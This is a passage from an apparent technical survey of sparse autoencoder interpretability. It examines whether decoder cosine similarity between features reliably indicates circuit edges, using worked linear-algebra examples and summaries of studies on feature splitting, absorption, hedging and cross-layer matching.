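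A good encoder would produce the pair with cosine 0.9. Suppose the later SAE also has a copy of $u$, with direction $(1, 0)$, that is often active together with $t$. The stream is then $a\,(1,0) + c\,(0.9, 0.436)$, and the encoder of $t$ has to recover $c$ whatever the value of $a$. It can do this only if it is orthogonal to $(1, 0)$, and $(0, 2.294)$ is the only such vector whose dot product with $d_t$ is 1. The effect of $u$ on $t$ vanishes because the directions are similar and the encoder has to separate them.

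The orthogonal pair is less natural as it stands. If the later SAE had a copy of $u$, a good encoder for $t$ would be $(0, 1)$, and the effect would be zero. But an intervening layer can supply the effect. Let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J d_u = (1,\, 0.8).$$

This layer keeps what is already in the stream and adds 0.8 units of $t$'s direction for every unit of $u$'s. The decoder cosine is still 0. With $e_t = (0,1)$, the direct term is also 0, but the total effect is 0.8. This is probably the most important case for circuits, because the model computes something new from $u$ instead of passing it along.

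A layer can also erase a direction. If $d_u$, $d_t$ and $e_t$ are all $(1, 0)$ but the layer between $u$ and $t$ erases the first coordinate, the decoder cosine is 1 even though the effect of $u$ on $t$ is zero.

### Thresholds and combinations

So far we have considered only the effect on the pre-activation, but a circuit depends on whether $t$ fires. Consider two upstream features $u$ and $v$ with directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and a downstream ReLU feature with $d_t = (0,0,1)$, $e_t = (1,1,1)$ and a constant of −1.5. All three pairwise decoder cosines are zero. If only one of $u$ and $v$ is active, with strength 1, the pre-activation is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and $t$ stays off. If both are active at strength 1, the pre-activation is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and $t$ fires.

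Whether $u$ affects $t$ therefore depends on $v$. Removing $u$ switches $t$ off when both $u$ and $v$ are active, but changes nothing when only $u$ is active. The gradient isn't reliable here either. With both active, it predicts that removing $u$ will lower $t$ by 1, but $t$ falls by only 0.5. With only $u$ active, the gradient from $v$ to $t$ is zero, although switching $v$ on at strength 1 would make $t$ fire.

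Changing the constant from −1.5 to −0.5 does not change any direction, cosine or dot product. But either upstream feature can now activate $t$ alone, and when both are active, removing one only lowers $t$ from 1.5 to 0.5. The circuit now computes "or" instead of "and", and no comparison of encoder and decoder directions could detect the difference. Ablating features one at a time would detect some of it, and ablations on triples of features, such as those by Droste and colleagues, can in principle detect more.

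In a TopK SAE, the threshold varies with the input because $t$ must be among the $k$ largest activations to be active. Feature $u$ could therefore switch $t$ off without changing $t$'s pre-activation, by strengthening another feature enough to push $t$ out of the top $k$.

### Decoder, activation and causal similarity

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, examine how decoder similarity relates to two other ways of comparing features. They consider features $j$ and $k$ from two SAEs trained at the same place in a model. Decoder similarity is $d_j \cdot d_k$, with unit-length directions. Activation similarity is

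$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_j}{q_j}\cdot\frac{h_k}{q_k}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and $q_j$ is the root mean square of $h_j$. Activation similarity is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each feature. If $F$ now stands for the rest of the model, from this activation to the output, removing $j$ changes the output by $\Delta_j(x) = F(x - h_j d_j) - F(x)$. Causal similarity is the average inner product of $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$, normalised in the same way.

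The paper's Proposition 1 states that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. The proof gives an explicit example in each direction.

Two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. Suppose every input to the autoencoder is $x = z g$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and $z$ is a non-negative number. Features $j$ and $k$ both have decoder direction $g$. Feature $j$ has activation $z$ when $z \leq 2$, feature $k$ has activation $z$ when $z > 2$, and each is otherwise off. Exactly one of them fires on any non-zero input and reconstructs it perfectly, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

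A standard ReLU encoder couldn't produce this example, because $j$ would have to switch off as its input grows. Adding one dimension makes it possible. Let $x = z g + s m$, where $m$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $g$, $z$ is between 0 and 4, and $s$ is 1 in legal texts and −1 in scientific ones. The encoder directions are $g + 2m$ for $j$ and $g - 2m$ for $k$, each with a constant of −2. In legal texts, the pre-activation of $j$ is $z$ and that of $k$ is $z - 4$, so only $j$ can fire. In scientific texts, these values swap, so only $k$ can fire. Both features have decoder direction $g$, and two more features can reconstruct $s m$.

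This version also shows a weakness of the virtual weight. Suppose $j$ is in an earlier layer and $k$ is in a later one, with nothing in between. The decoder cosine and $e_k \cdot d_j$ are both 1, but removing $j$ never changes the activation of $k$, because $k$ stays off in legal texts with or without $j$ and $j$ is already off in scientific texts.

When one feature absorbs part of another, the two can also end up with very similar decoder directions even though they never fire together. In an idealised model of absorption by Suvorikova and colleagues, a specific feature such as "dog" implies a general one such as "animal". Whenever the specific feature applies, the SAE switches the general one off, and a combined feature writes both contributions. If $c$ is the ratio of the general contribution to the specific one, and their original directions are orthogonal, the combined direction has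 a cosine of $c/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$ with the general direction. For $c = 1$ this is 0.71.

Two features can have orthogonal decoder directions and still always fire together. Let $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose feature $j$ contributes $z g_1$ to the reconstruction and feature $k$ contributes $z g_2$. Their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. An ordinary encoder can produce these activations, but training would discourage them, because a single feature with direction $(g_1 + g_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}\,z$ gives the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two, and with an $L_1$ penalty of $1.41z$ instead of $2z$. Orthogonal features that usually but not always fire together would be easier to find in a trained SAE.

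Proposition 1 only concerns what is possible, so decoder similarity and activation similarity can still be correlated in practice. They were for the closely matched features of the two GPT-2 dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. But any such correlation has to be measured in particular SAEs, because it doesn't follow from the geometry.

Proposition 2 brings in causal similarity. Suppose that the Jacobian $J$ from this activation to the output is the same for every input. To first order, removing $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j J d_j$, and removing $k$ changes it by $-h_k J d_k$. The average inner product of the two changes is $\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]\,(J d_j \cdot J d_k)$, and dividing by their sizes gives

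$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

For example, suppose two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, always with strength 1, and share 600 of them. Their activation similarity is 0.6. If the transformed directions $J d_j$ and $J d_k$ have a cosine of 0.5, the causal similarity is 0.3. Its absolute value can't exceed 0.6 for any directions, so features that rarely fire together can't have a high causal similarity under this definition.

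Causal similarity depends on the cosine between $J d_j$ and $J d_k$, the decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them, which can be very different from the cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$. If the output depends only on the sum of what two orthogonal features write, removing either has the same effect, and $\cos(J d_j, J d_k) = 1$. Conversely, suppose $d_j$ is proportional to $(1, 0.1)$ and $d_k$ to $(1, -0.1)$, so their cosine is 0.98. If the rest of the model ignores the first coordinate, their effects point in exactly opposite directions, and the causal similarity is $-\rho_{\text{act}}$.

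A high cosine does guarantee something, though. For any vector $r$ that a later layer uses to read the stream directly,

$$|r \cdot d_j - r \cdot d_k| \;\leq\; \lVert r \rVert \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(d_j, d_k)} .$$

At a cosine of 0.98, the two readings can differ by at most about 0.2 times the length of $r$. The opposite effects in the example are only about 0.1 each, but causal similarity doesn't show how small they are because it divides by their size. So features with very similar decoder directions can have opposite effects on the output only if the model is insensitive to most of what they write. This supports the idea that such features usually have similar downstream effects, at least when they fire on the same inputs.

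Real Jacobians vary from input to input. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the limit still holds if inputs on which both features strongly affect the output get more weight. They also bound the error from ignoring curvature, but the curvature must be bounded along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one. Their example is $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$, where the slope is 1. Removing a contribution of 1 changes the output by $-1 - K$, while the linear estimate is −1. With $K = 10$, the actual change is 11 times the estimate, even though the curvature at the starting point is zero.

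Causal similarity compares how two features affect the output, so a high value doesn't imply an edge between them. Two duplicates in the same dictionary can have a causal similarity of 1 even though neither affects the other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, removing either the Texas features or the "say a capital" features would presumably make "Austin" less likely, but this wouldn't show that one group activates the other. Like decoder cosine, causal similarity is also symmetric, so it can't determine an edge's direction. The propositions don't establish how often decoder and causal similarity differ in trained SAEs, and the paper's main experiments use activation similarity.

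### Two Gram matrices

The difference between comparing decoders and following an effect comes down to two matrices, which Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, set side by side. Put the decoder directions of one SAE in the columns of $D$ and the encoder directions in the columns of $W$. The decoder Gram matrix $D^{\top}D$ has entries $d_i \cdot d_j$, which are the decoder cosines when the columns have length one. The cross-Gram matrix $W^{\top}D$ has entries $e_i \cdot d_j$, which measure how strongly the encoder of $i$ responds to what $j$ writes. The decoder Gram matrix is always symmetric, but the cross-Gram matrix needn't be. For the pair with cosine 0.9, if $u$'s copy in the later SAE has the encoder $(1, 0)$ and $t$ has $(0, 2.294)$, the matrices are

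$$D^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The encoder of $u$'s copy responds to what $t$ writes, but the encoder of $t$ does not respond to what the copy writes. Whether the two matrices agree depends on how the SAE's encoder is set.

| Encoder | Entry $e_i \cdot d_j$ for $i \neq j$ | Agreement with the decoder cosine |
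|---|---|---|
| Tied: $e_i = d_i$ | $\cos(d_i, d_j)$ | Exact |
| Tied direction, free length: $e_i = \alpha_i d_i$ | $\alpha_i \cos(d_i, d_j)$ | Up to one factor per feature |
| Ideal untied encoder for a given set of active features | 0 | Only if the cosine is also 0 |

Least squares gives the ideal untied encoder. For a set $S$ of active features whose decoder directions are linearly independent, the best activations are $(D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}D_S^{\top}x$. The corresponding encoder is $W_S = D_S(D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}$, which satisfies $W_S^{\top}D_S = I$. Each feature therefore responds with strength one to its own direction and does not respond to the other active directions, however similar they are. A real SAE can only approximate this because it uses one encoder for all inputs, while the ideal encoder depends on which features are active.

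Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features and a target of 40 active at a time. In the untied versions, pairs of features that often fired strongly together tended to have positive decoder cosines. These are the pairs a researcher would most readily suspect of working together, but their entries in the cross-Gram matrix, which measure how strongly one feature's encoder responds to the other's decoder direction, were close to zero.

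Tying the encoder and decoder weights changes the angles between decoder directions. The encoder can't be adjusted separately to avoid responding to a similar direction, so training has to separate the directions themselves. For a tied SAE with unit-norm columns and no bias, Costa and Tolooshams prove that when two features are active together, a small gradient step generally lowers their squared cosine. In their experiments, the pairs that fired together most often and most strongly had cosines near zero, while overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training. In such an SAE, a high cosine may even indicate that two features are rarely active together.

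What decoder cosine does determine, together with the activations, is how contributions add up. With unit columns and no offset,

$$\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i h_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} h_i h_j \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

In the untied SAEs, the absolute values of the cross terms added up to roughly 40 to 50% of the average of $\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2$. So near-orthogonality across a dictionary doesn't mean that the features active on a given input contribute independently. Costa and Tolooshams add that these terms don't establish causal relevance.

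The analysis so far covers features within one SAE, where no feature drives another. Edges between SAEs at two layers depend on $W_2^{\top} J(x) D_1$, which combines the later encoders with the earlier decoders, while the matrix of decoder cosines is $D_2^{\top}D_1$. But if the later dictionary has its own copies of the earlier features, its encoders should, for the same reason as within one SAE, barely respond to the directions of other active features. The near-zero responses would then carry over to the direct path between layers, though this remains to be tested.

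### How far encoders and decoders diverge

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared each feature's encoder and decoder directions in an SAE with 9,216 features, trained on 1,536-dimensional embeddings of computer science abstracts. Each feature's two directions were parallel before training, and afterwards the average cosine between them was 0.57. Features with close neighbours tended to have slightly larger gaps between the two directions, as one would expect if encoders turn away from competing directions. Because this SAE was trained on text embeddings rather than a transformer's residual stream, the average for other SAEs could be quite different.

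A simple argument about angles shows how much a gap of this size matters. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $e_t$ and $d_t$, and $\beta$ the angle between $d_u$ and $d_t$. The angle between $e_t$ and $d_u$ can't be larger than $\alpha + \beta$ or smaller than the difference between them. The direct effect must therefore be positive whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is below 90 degrees, which for acute angles is the same as

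$$\cos^2(e_t, d_t) + \cos^2(d_u, d_t) > 1 .$$

If a feature's encoder and decoder have a cosine of 0.57, the condition holds for decoder cosines above 0.82. At a decoder cosine of 0.9, the cosine between $e_t$ and $d_u$ lies between 0.15 and 0.87, so the effect is positive but could be weak or strong. At a decoder cosine of 0.35, about the average for nearest neighbours in the BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the range is −0.57 to 0.97, so the effect could be positive or negative.

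When two features fire together, the ideal encoder for each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. This puts $\alpha + \beta$ exactly on the 90-degree boundary, so the direct effect is zero. In the 0.9 example, the cosine between $e_t$ and $d_t$ is 0.436, and $0.436^2 + 0.9^2 = 1$, which satisfies this condition.

### When cosine would be a good proxy

Suppose that $e_t$ is nearly parallel to $d_t$, and that the layers in between leave $d_u$ nearly unchanged. Then

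$$e_t \cdot J(x)\, d_u \approx \lVert e_t \rVert \cos(d_t, d_u),$$

and decoder cosine does track the effect of $u$ on the pre-activation of $t$. To compare effects on different downstream features, their encoders also have to be of similar length. For the effect to reach the activation, $u$ and $t$ have to be active on the same inputs, and $t$ has to be far enough above its threshold, or depend on $u$ to cross it.

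A feature that the residual stream carries from one layer to the next can meet all of these conditions, but then the later feature is nearly a copy of the earlier one. The proxy therefore works best when the model does little computation between the two features. It fails for edges like Dallas to Texas if the two directions differ, because the whole effect then passes through $J_g$.

A low cosine is weaker evidence still, because even with perfectly tied encoders it rules out only a direct effect. One feature may still have a large effect on the other through the intervening layers.

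There is little reason to use decoder cosine as a stand-in for the direct effect. Anyone who has the decoder of one SAE and the encoder of the other can compute $e_t \cdot d_u$ for every pair with a single matrix multiplication and no data, just as they would compute decoder cosine. $J(x)$ is harder to compute because it requires running the model on inputs.

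## What decoder similarity has been used to find

Decoder similarity has worked best for deciding whether two SAEs trained on the same activations have learned the same feature. It has also helped researchers find the parts that features share and, in one case, a group of features that the model uses together. There is much less evidence that it can find links between layers, where one feature might drive another.

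### Matching features across dictionaries

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask used decoder similarity to study what a larger SAE learns that a smaller one doesn't. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on activations from the same point in GPT-2 Small. For each feature in the larger SAE of a pair, they computed its decoder cosine with every feature in the smaller one and kept the highest value. A feature for the word "with" in the 1,536-feature SAE had a cosine of 0.99 with a feature in the 768-feature SAE, and both fired strongly on that word. The closest match for a "make sure" feature had a cosine of only 0.352 and fired on words like "suggest" and "note".

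Bussmann and Leask then tested whether similar directions carry the same information by adding each of the 1,536 features to the smaller SAE, one at a time. Adding a feature should lower the reconstruction error if the smaller SAE lacks that feature's information. If the smaller SAE already has it, the same contribution is counted twice and the error should rise. They divided the features at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

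| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Features that lowered the error | Features that raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Of the features at or below the cosine cut-off, 96% lowered the error, so a low cosine was a very good sign that a feature was new. A high cosine was a weaker sign of duplication, because about a third of the features above the cut-off also lowered the error. This is expected, since at a cosine of 0.7 about half of a direction's squared length comes from a component perpendicular to the direction it matches.

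A general cosine cut-off for counting two features as the same is hard to justify. Bussmann and Leask call 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which develops the same method further, uses 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

Matching also runs into feature splitting. Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE splits into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the SAE with 49,152, and that the weekday direction is close to the mean of the day directions. Suppose the seven day directions all have cosine $c$ with one another. The cosine between their mean and any one of them is then

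$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 6c}{7}}.$$

For $c = 0.5$, the similarity is 0.76, so a cut-off of 0.7 links the weekday feature to all seven days. For $c = 0.3$, it is 0.63, and the same cut-off links the feature to none of them. Whether a general feature "matches" its specific versions therefore depends on how similar those versions are to each other. The links are useful, but they connect a concept to its special cases, which is closer to group membership than to identity.

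### Redundancy within one dictionary

Comparing decoder directions within a single dictionary also finds near-duplicate features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues for comparing decoders rather than encoders because sparsity pushes encoder directions nearly perpendicular to the mean activation, whatever they detect. A transformer's activations cluster around a dominant mean direction, so a feature whose encoder pointed close to that direction would fire on almost every input.

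Training also tends to remove duplicate encoders. Two features with the same encoder direction and the same constant would always fire together with equal strength, so a single feature could replace both, as shown above. The standard objective does not discourage two features from sharing a decoder direction while firing on different inputs, so this redundancy can survive training.

This is a good argument about redundancy, but it doesn't apply to circuits. Whether an upstream feature affects a downstream one depends on the encoder, so any search for edges between features has to account for it.

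*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also tests whether features with similar decoder directions have similar meanings. A language model wrote a short explanation of what each feature responds to, and the researchers compared the explanations using a model that turns sentences into vectors. Over 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation between decoder cosine and explanation similarity was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the SAEs. Features with similar directions therefore tend to have similar meanings, although a correlation of 0.42 leaves room for many exceptions.

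Features with similar decoder directions can have similar effects but fire on different inputs. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one feature fires on definite articles and another in possessive contexts, such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The researchers added each decoder direction separately, scaled to equal length, at positions where neither feature was naturally active. Both additions usually made the same chosen token more likely, and the cosine between their effects was 0.943.

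The paper calls this pattern feature sharding. It isn't rare. In a wider sample of pairs with similar decoders, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3%, one feature's firing positions lay largely inside the other's. Someone steering the model could treat two shards as one feature, but someone tracing what caused an output would need to know which of them fired and why.

The features that account for most of the activation also have more redundant neighbours. In the median SAE, the top quarter of features by average share of activation had 1.64 times as many as the average feature. Anyone who starts a circuit analysis with the most active features will therefore encounter near-duplicates early.

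### Breaking a direction into parts

Some features in a larger SAE resemble several features in a smaller one. Composition explains this better than splitting does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates composition with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for each coloured shape. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution even though the six simpler features describe the network better.

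If the six original directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the direction for "blue square" is $(\text{blue} + \text{square})/\sqrt{2}$. Its cosine is 0.71 with "blue", 0.5 with "blue circle" and 0 with "red circle". Linking all pairs above 0.4 would put the nine combinations in a single group, even though many of them are orthogonal to each other. The cosine of 0.5 between "blue square" and "blue circle" comes entirely from their shared colour, and if each input contains one shape, the two never fire together and neither affects the other.

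A meta-SAE looks for such shared parts. Like the second SAE in Levinson's method, it trains on the decoder directions of another SAE, and it approximates each one as a sum of a few meta-features:

$$d_j \approx \sum_k a_{jk}\, m_k .$$

The researchers aimed for only about four active meta-features per decoder direction. In their main example, a feature for Einstein decomposes into meta-features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The meta-features also resemble the features of smaller SAEs, as one would expect if larger SAEs combine simpler features.

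If the meta-features are nearly orthogonal and have length one, then $d_i \cdot d_j \approx \sum_k a_{ik} a_{jk}$, where $a_{ik}$ is the weight of meta-feature $k$ in decoder direction $d_i$. The cosine between two decoder directions therefore sums the contributions of the meta-features they share. A meta-SAE can identify those meta-features and so show why the directions are similar, which can't be recovered from the cosine alone.

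Using a meta-SAE to split the Einstein feature's decoder direction into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany" can't show how the model arrived at the feature. The model might detect a German scientist first and identify Einstein from that, or it might detect the name and then write "scientist" and "Germany" into the residual stream as facts about him. The decoder direction could be the same in both cases, even though the causal order is reversed. The parts also depend on the size and sparsity chosen for the meta-SAE, as with any SAE.

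### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) make the best case for decoder similarity. They used it to search for features that need more than one dimension, such as a circle on which each day of the week has its own position.

The simplest procedure connects every pair of decoder directions whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Spectral clustering, a more elaborate way of dividing the same similarity graph, has also been used. An SAE that represented a circle with only two directions would need both of them on most inputs. The sparsity penalty therefore favours learning many directions spread around the circle. Neighbouring directions have high cosines, so clustering can group them.

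If seven decoder directions, one for each day of the week, were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the cosine would be 0.62 between neighbours, −0.22 between days two steps apart, and −0.90 between days three steps apart. Monday and Thursday would point in almost opposite directions and end up in the same cluster only because a chain of neighbours connects them. Engels and colleagues found a structure closer to a cone, because the points also vary along a shared "intensity" direction. If the shared part of each decoder direction were as long as the circular part, the three cosines would be 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, so a search for individual pairs would still miss Monday and Thursday.

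Engels and colleagues clustered the features of SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. For each cluster, they ran the SAE with only that cluster's features and plotted the output along its main axes of variation. The days of the week and the months of the year appeared in order around circles in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

The researchers also scored each GPT-2 cluster on two measures, so that they weren't relying only on what looked like a circle. The first was whether some rotation splits the points into two nearly independent coordinates, in which case two ordinary features would be enough to describe them. The second was how many of the points lie close to zero along some direction, since a high number suggests a mixture of features that don't occur together. Of 1,000 clusters, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the combined score. The researchers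 found few other clusters they could interpret, and they don't know whether the method missed them or there are few to find.

Finding a circle among the decoder directions doesn't show that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has these circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", about what random guessing would give. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49, and 125 of 144 on the equivalent task for months.

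Engels and colleagues tested the circles by intervention in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fitted a plane in which the activations for the seven days form a circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. If the model computes the answer from the circle, it should answer as if the prompt had named the other day. In early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

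The researchers had fitted that plane to the task prompts, so they repeated the test in Mistral with the plane from the SAE clustering at layer 8. They subtracted the score of the new target from the score of the originally correct answer, so a negative value means that the model now preferred the target. The result was −2.58 with the fitted plane and −2.01 with the clustered plane. The researchers had therefore used decoder cosines, without the calendar task, to find a plane that the model uses.

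The experiment is evidence that the group of day features matters, but it doesn't suggest that they form a chain in which the Monday feature drives the Tuesday feature. The features mark alternative positions on a circle. The circuit that adds two days to Monday must also read the number and produce the answer, and the clustering doesn't identify those steps. Later work, covered below with the co-activation methods, tests decoder clustering on other concept manifolds, which are curved families of related concepts.

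### Following features from layer to layer

The clustered plane also worked at nearby layers. At layer 6 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues measured −2.32 using the plane found at layer 8, compared with 0.029 for a plane fitted to the prompts at layer 8. The simplest explanation is that the residual stream carries the circle through these layers with little change. Studies that match features across layers have found a lot of this persistence, which is easy to mistake for computation.

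Balcells and colleagues compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small by their activations rather than their decoder directions. They concluded that many features pass through from the previous layer, while others become more specialised or behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier features. The combinations are more interesting for circuits, but decoder cosine similarity is poorly suited to finding them. In the three-dimensional "and" example above, all the decoder directions are orthogonal even though the downstream feature fires only when both upstream features are active.

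SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov introduced in 2024, uses only weights to pair the features of one layer with those of another. It first folds each feature's activation threshold $\theta_i$ into its weights, so the decoder direction $d_i$, which has length one, becomes $\theta_i d_i$. The length of this vector is the size of the smallest contribution the feature makes when it fires. The method then chooses the pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between the features' parameters. Without folding, the squared distance between two decoder directions would be $2 - 2\cos(d_i, d_j)$, and the best pairing for them would be the one with the highest total cosine. Folding makes the distance depend on scale as well as direction. For example, two features with identical directions but thresholds of 1 and 3 have a squared distance of 4, whereas two orthogonal features with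 thresholds of 1 have a squared distance of 2.

In experiments on Gemma 2, features persisted over several layers, and matched features could approximate the activations of a later layer. Both results support using the matching to recognise the same feature in different layers. But the approximation should work best where the layers in between change the activations little, so its success is evidence of persistence. One-to-one matching also has to pair every feature, including any that the later layer has just created.

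Laptev and colleagues use cosine similarity to trace whether a feature persists, changes or first appears at each layer. They compare each feature with those of the attention output, the MLP output and the previous residual stream. If a feature resembles one in the MLP output but none in the previous residual stream, the MLP probably added it. This is more informative than matching residual streams alone because it can show where a new direction entered.

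Decoder similarity shows which layer produced a feature, but not which input the layer used to produce it. For example, if an MLP layer reads a Dallas feature and writes a Texas feature, the method should correctly attribute the Texas feature to that layer, but it could miss the edge from the Dallas feature.

Laptev and colleagues also steered the model's text towards or away from a theme by amplifying or suppressing matched features at several layers. This shows that the matched features influence the output, but copies of one feature carried through the residual stream would too, so it doesn't show that the earlier features produce the later ones. Their ablation test, discussed below, addresses that question.

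### What a high cosine often reflects instead

Similar decoder directions often result from SAE training. The most familiar case is feature splitting, as when a general feature for days of the week splits into seven features, one for each day. The seven features remain similar because they share the general day-of-the-week component, but they are alternatives rather than steps in a computation.

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a feature for cities in the United States that fails to fire on New York and Detroit because features for those cities fire instead. As in the "dog" and "animal" example above, the specific feature's decoder direction then includes the general direction as well as its own. If the two parts are equally large, the cosine between the two features' decoder directions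 is 0.71. The general feature can still stay off if its encoder points partly away from the specific direction. If the general direction $g$ and the specific direction $s$ are orthogonal and of length one, the encoder direction $g - s$ has an inner product of zero with the combined direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$, so the general feature's encoder doesn't respond to the specific feature despite the high decoder cosine.

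Chanin and colleagues identify a problem called hedging, which happens when an SAE has too few features to track every concept and the concepts are correlated. A feature that should represent one concept then also picks up part of another that has no feature of its own.

In one of their toy models, "animal" and "dog" could stand for two orthogonal directions of length one. The dog direction is present in 20% of the cases where the animal direction is, and never without it. The SAE has only one feature. If it learns the animal direction exactly, it reconstructs 80% of these cases perfectly and misses the whole dog part in the rest, for an average squared error of 0.2. It can do better by tilting towards "dog". Ignoring biases and the sparsity penalty, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of

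$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is proportional to $(1, 0.236)$ and lowers the average error to 0.153. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained ended up with a dog component about a quarter the size of the animal component, close to this prediction. Raising the $L_1$ penalty didn't help, because the tilt doesn't make the feature fire any more often. When the two concepts tended to avoid each other instead, the feature picked up a negative component of the second one.

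Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider SAEs, while hedging comes from the reconstruction loss and gets worse in narrower ones. Absorption changes the encoder and decoder differently, whereas hedging mixes another concept into both in about the same way.

Absorption and hedging should affect decoder cosines very differently. Absorption can produce a cosine of 0.71 from a single pair of concepts. Hedging usually has a smaller effect. Suppose two unrelated features each pick up a quarter of the same untracked concept, giving directions proportional to $a + 0.25c$ and $b + 0.25c$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ orthogonal. Their cosine is $1/17$, or about 0.06. If they share ten such concepts, it rises to 0.38. Hedging might therefore partly explain why cosines in trained decoders are generally higher than those between random directions, though nobody seems to have measured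 how much it contributes.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs trained on language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unextended copy. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new features as the new features take over representing their own concepts. The researchers subtracted the shift along random directions to account for noise. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

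Low cosines also don't rule out hedging, where a feature mixes several concepts. The Matryoshka SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested had much lower nearest-neighbour cosines than the BatchTopK ones. But Chanin and colleagues find that Matryoshka SAEs, while reducing absorption, have more hedging because their inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs.

### The dual encoding hypothesis

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, interprets overlap between features much more ambitiously, proposing that networks compress two kinds of information into the same activations: which concepts are present, and how those concepts combine. For example, "surprise" combined with "birthday" produces joy, while "surprise" combined with "diagnosis" produces anxiety. Non-orthogonal directions are usually explained as interference that arises because the network has more features than dimensions.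 Under Claflin's proposal, they would also encode computation.

If this were right, the angles between features could be a direct guide to circuits. Claflin tested the idea on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B by adding a second component to a TopK SAE with 50,000 features. This component also uses the feature activations $h_i$ to help reconstruct the original activation. It has a linear part, $\sum_i h_i w_i$, and a nonlinear part based on the pairwise products $h_i h_j$.

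When trained together, the two components had a reconstruction error of 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE alone, and roughly halved the damage that reconstruction did to the model's predictions. In an experiment on a simpler version, trained in stages, Claflin changed the activation of one unit from the nonlinear part. The effect on the model's word choice depended jointly on formality and emotion, with a statistically significant interaction ($p = 0.027$). This is some evidence that combinations of features carry information that a plain SAE leaves out, but it comes from one unit, chosen out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same kinds of text.

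But most of the improvement came from the linear part. On its own it reduced the damage to the predictions by 50.9%, and adding the nonlinear part raised this only to 51.9%. If the linear part uses the same activations as the SAE's decoder, then

$$\sum_i h_i d_i + \sum_i h_i w_i = \sum_i h_i\,(d_i + w_i),$$

so it amounts to a second set of decoder directions added to the first. It may well improve the reconstruction, but it can't represent an interaction such as "surprise" meaning something different next to "birthday".

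The strongest objection is that the evidence concerns the lengths of feature vectors rather than the angles between them. Claflin compared the inner products between different features in the joint model and the plain SAE, and found similar orthogonality in both. The squared lengths of the features' weight vectors did differ, falling into two groups in the joint model, with averages of about 0.05 and 0.37. Claflin interprets the features with short vectors as specialized for integration, because a larger share of their total weight goes to the new component. But when a feature has little weight in the SAE's own decoder, the new component's share is larger almost automatically. And since the linear reconstruction depends only on $d_i + w_i$, training can move length from one vector to the other without changing that reconstruction.

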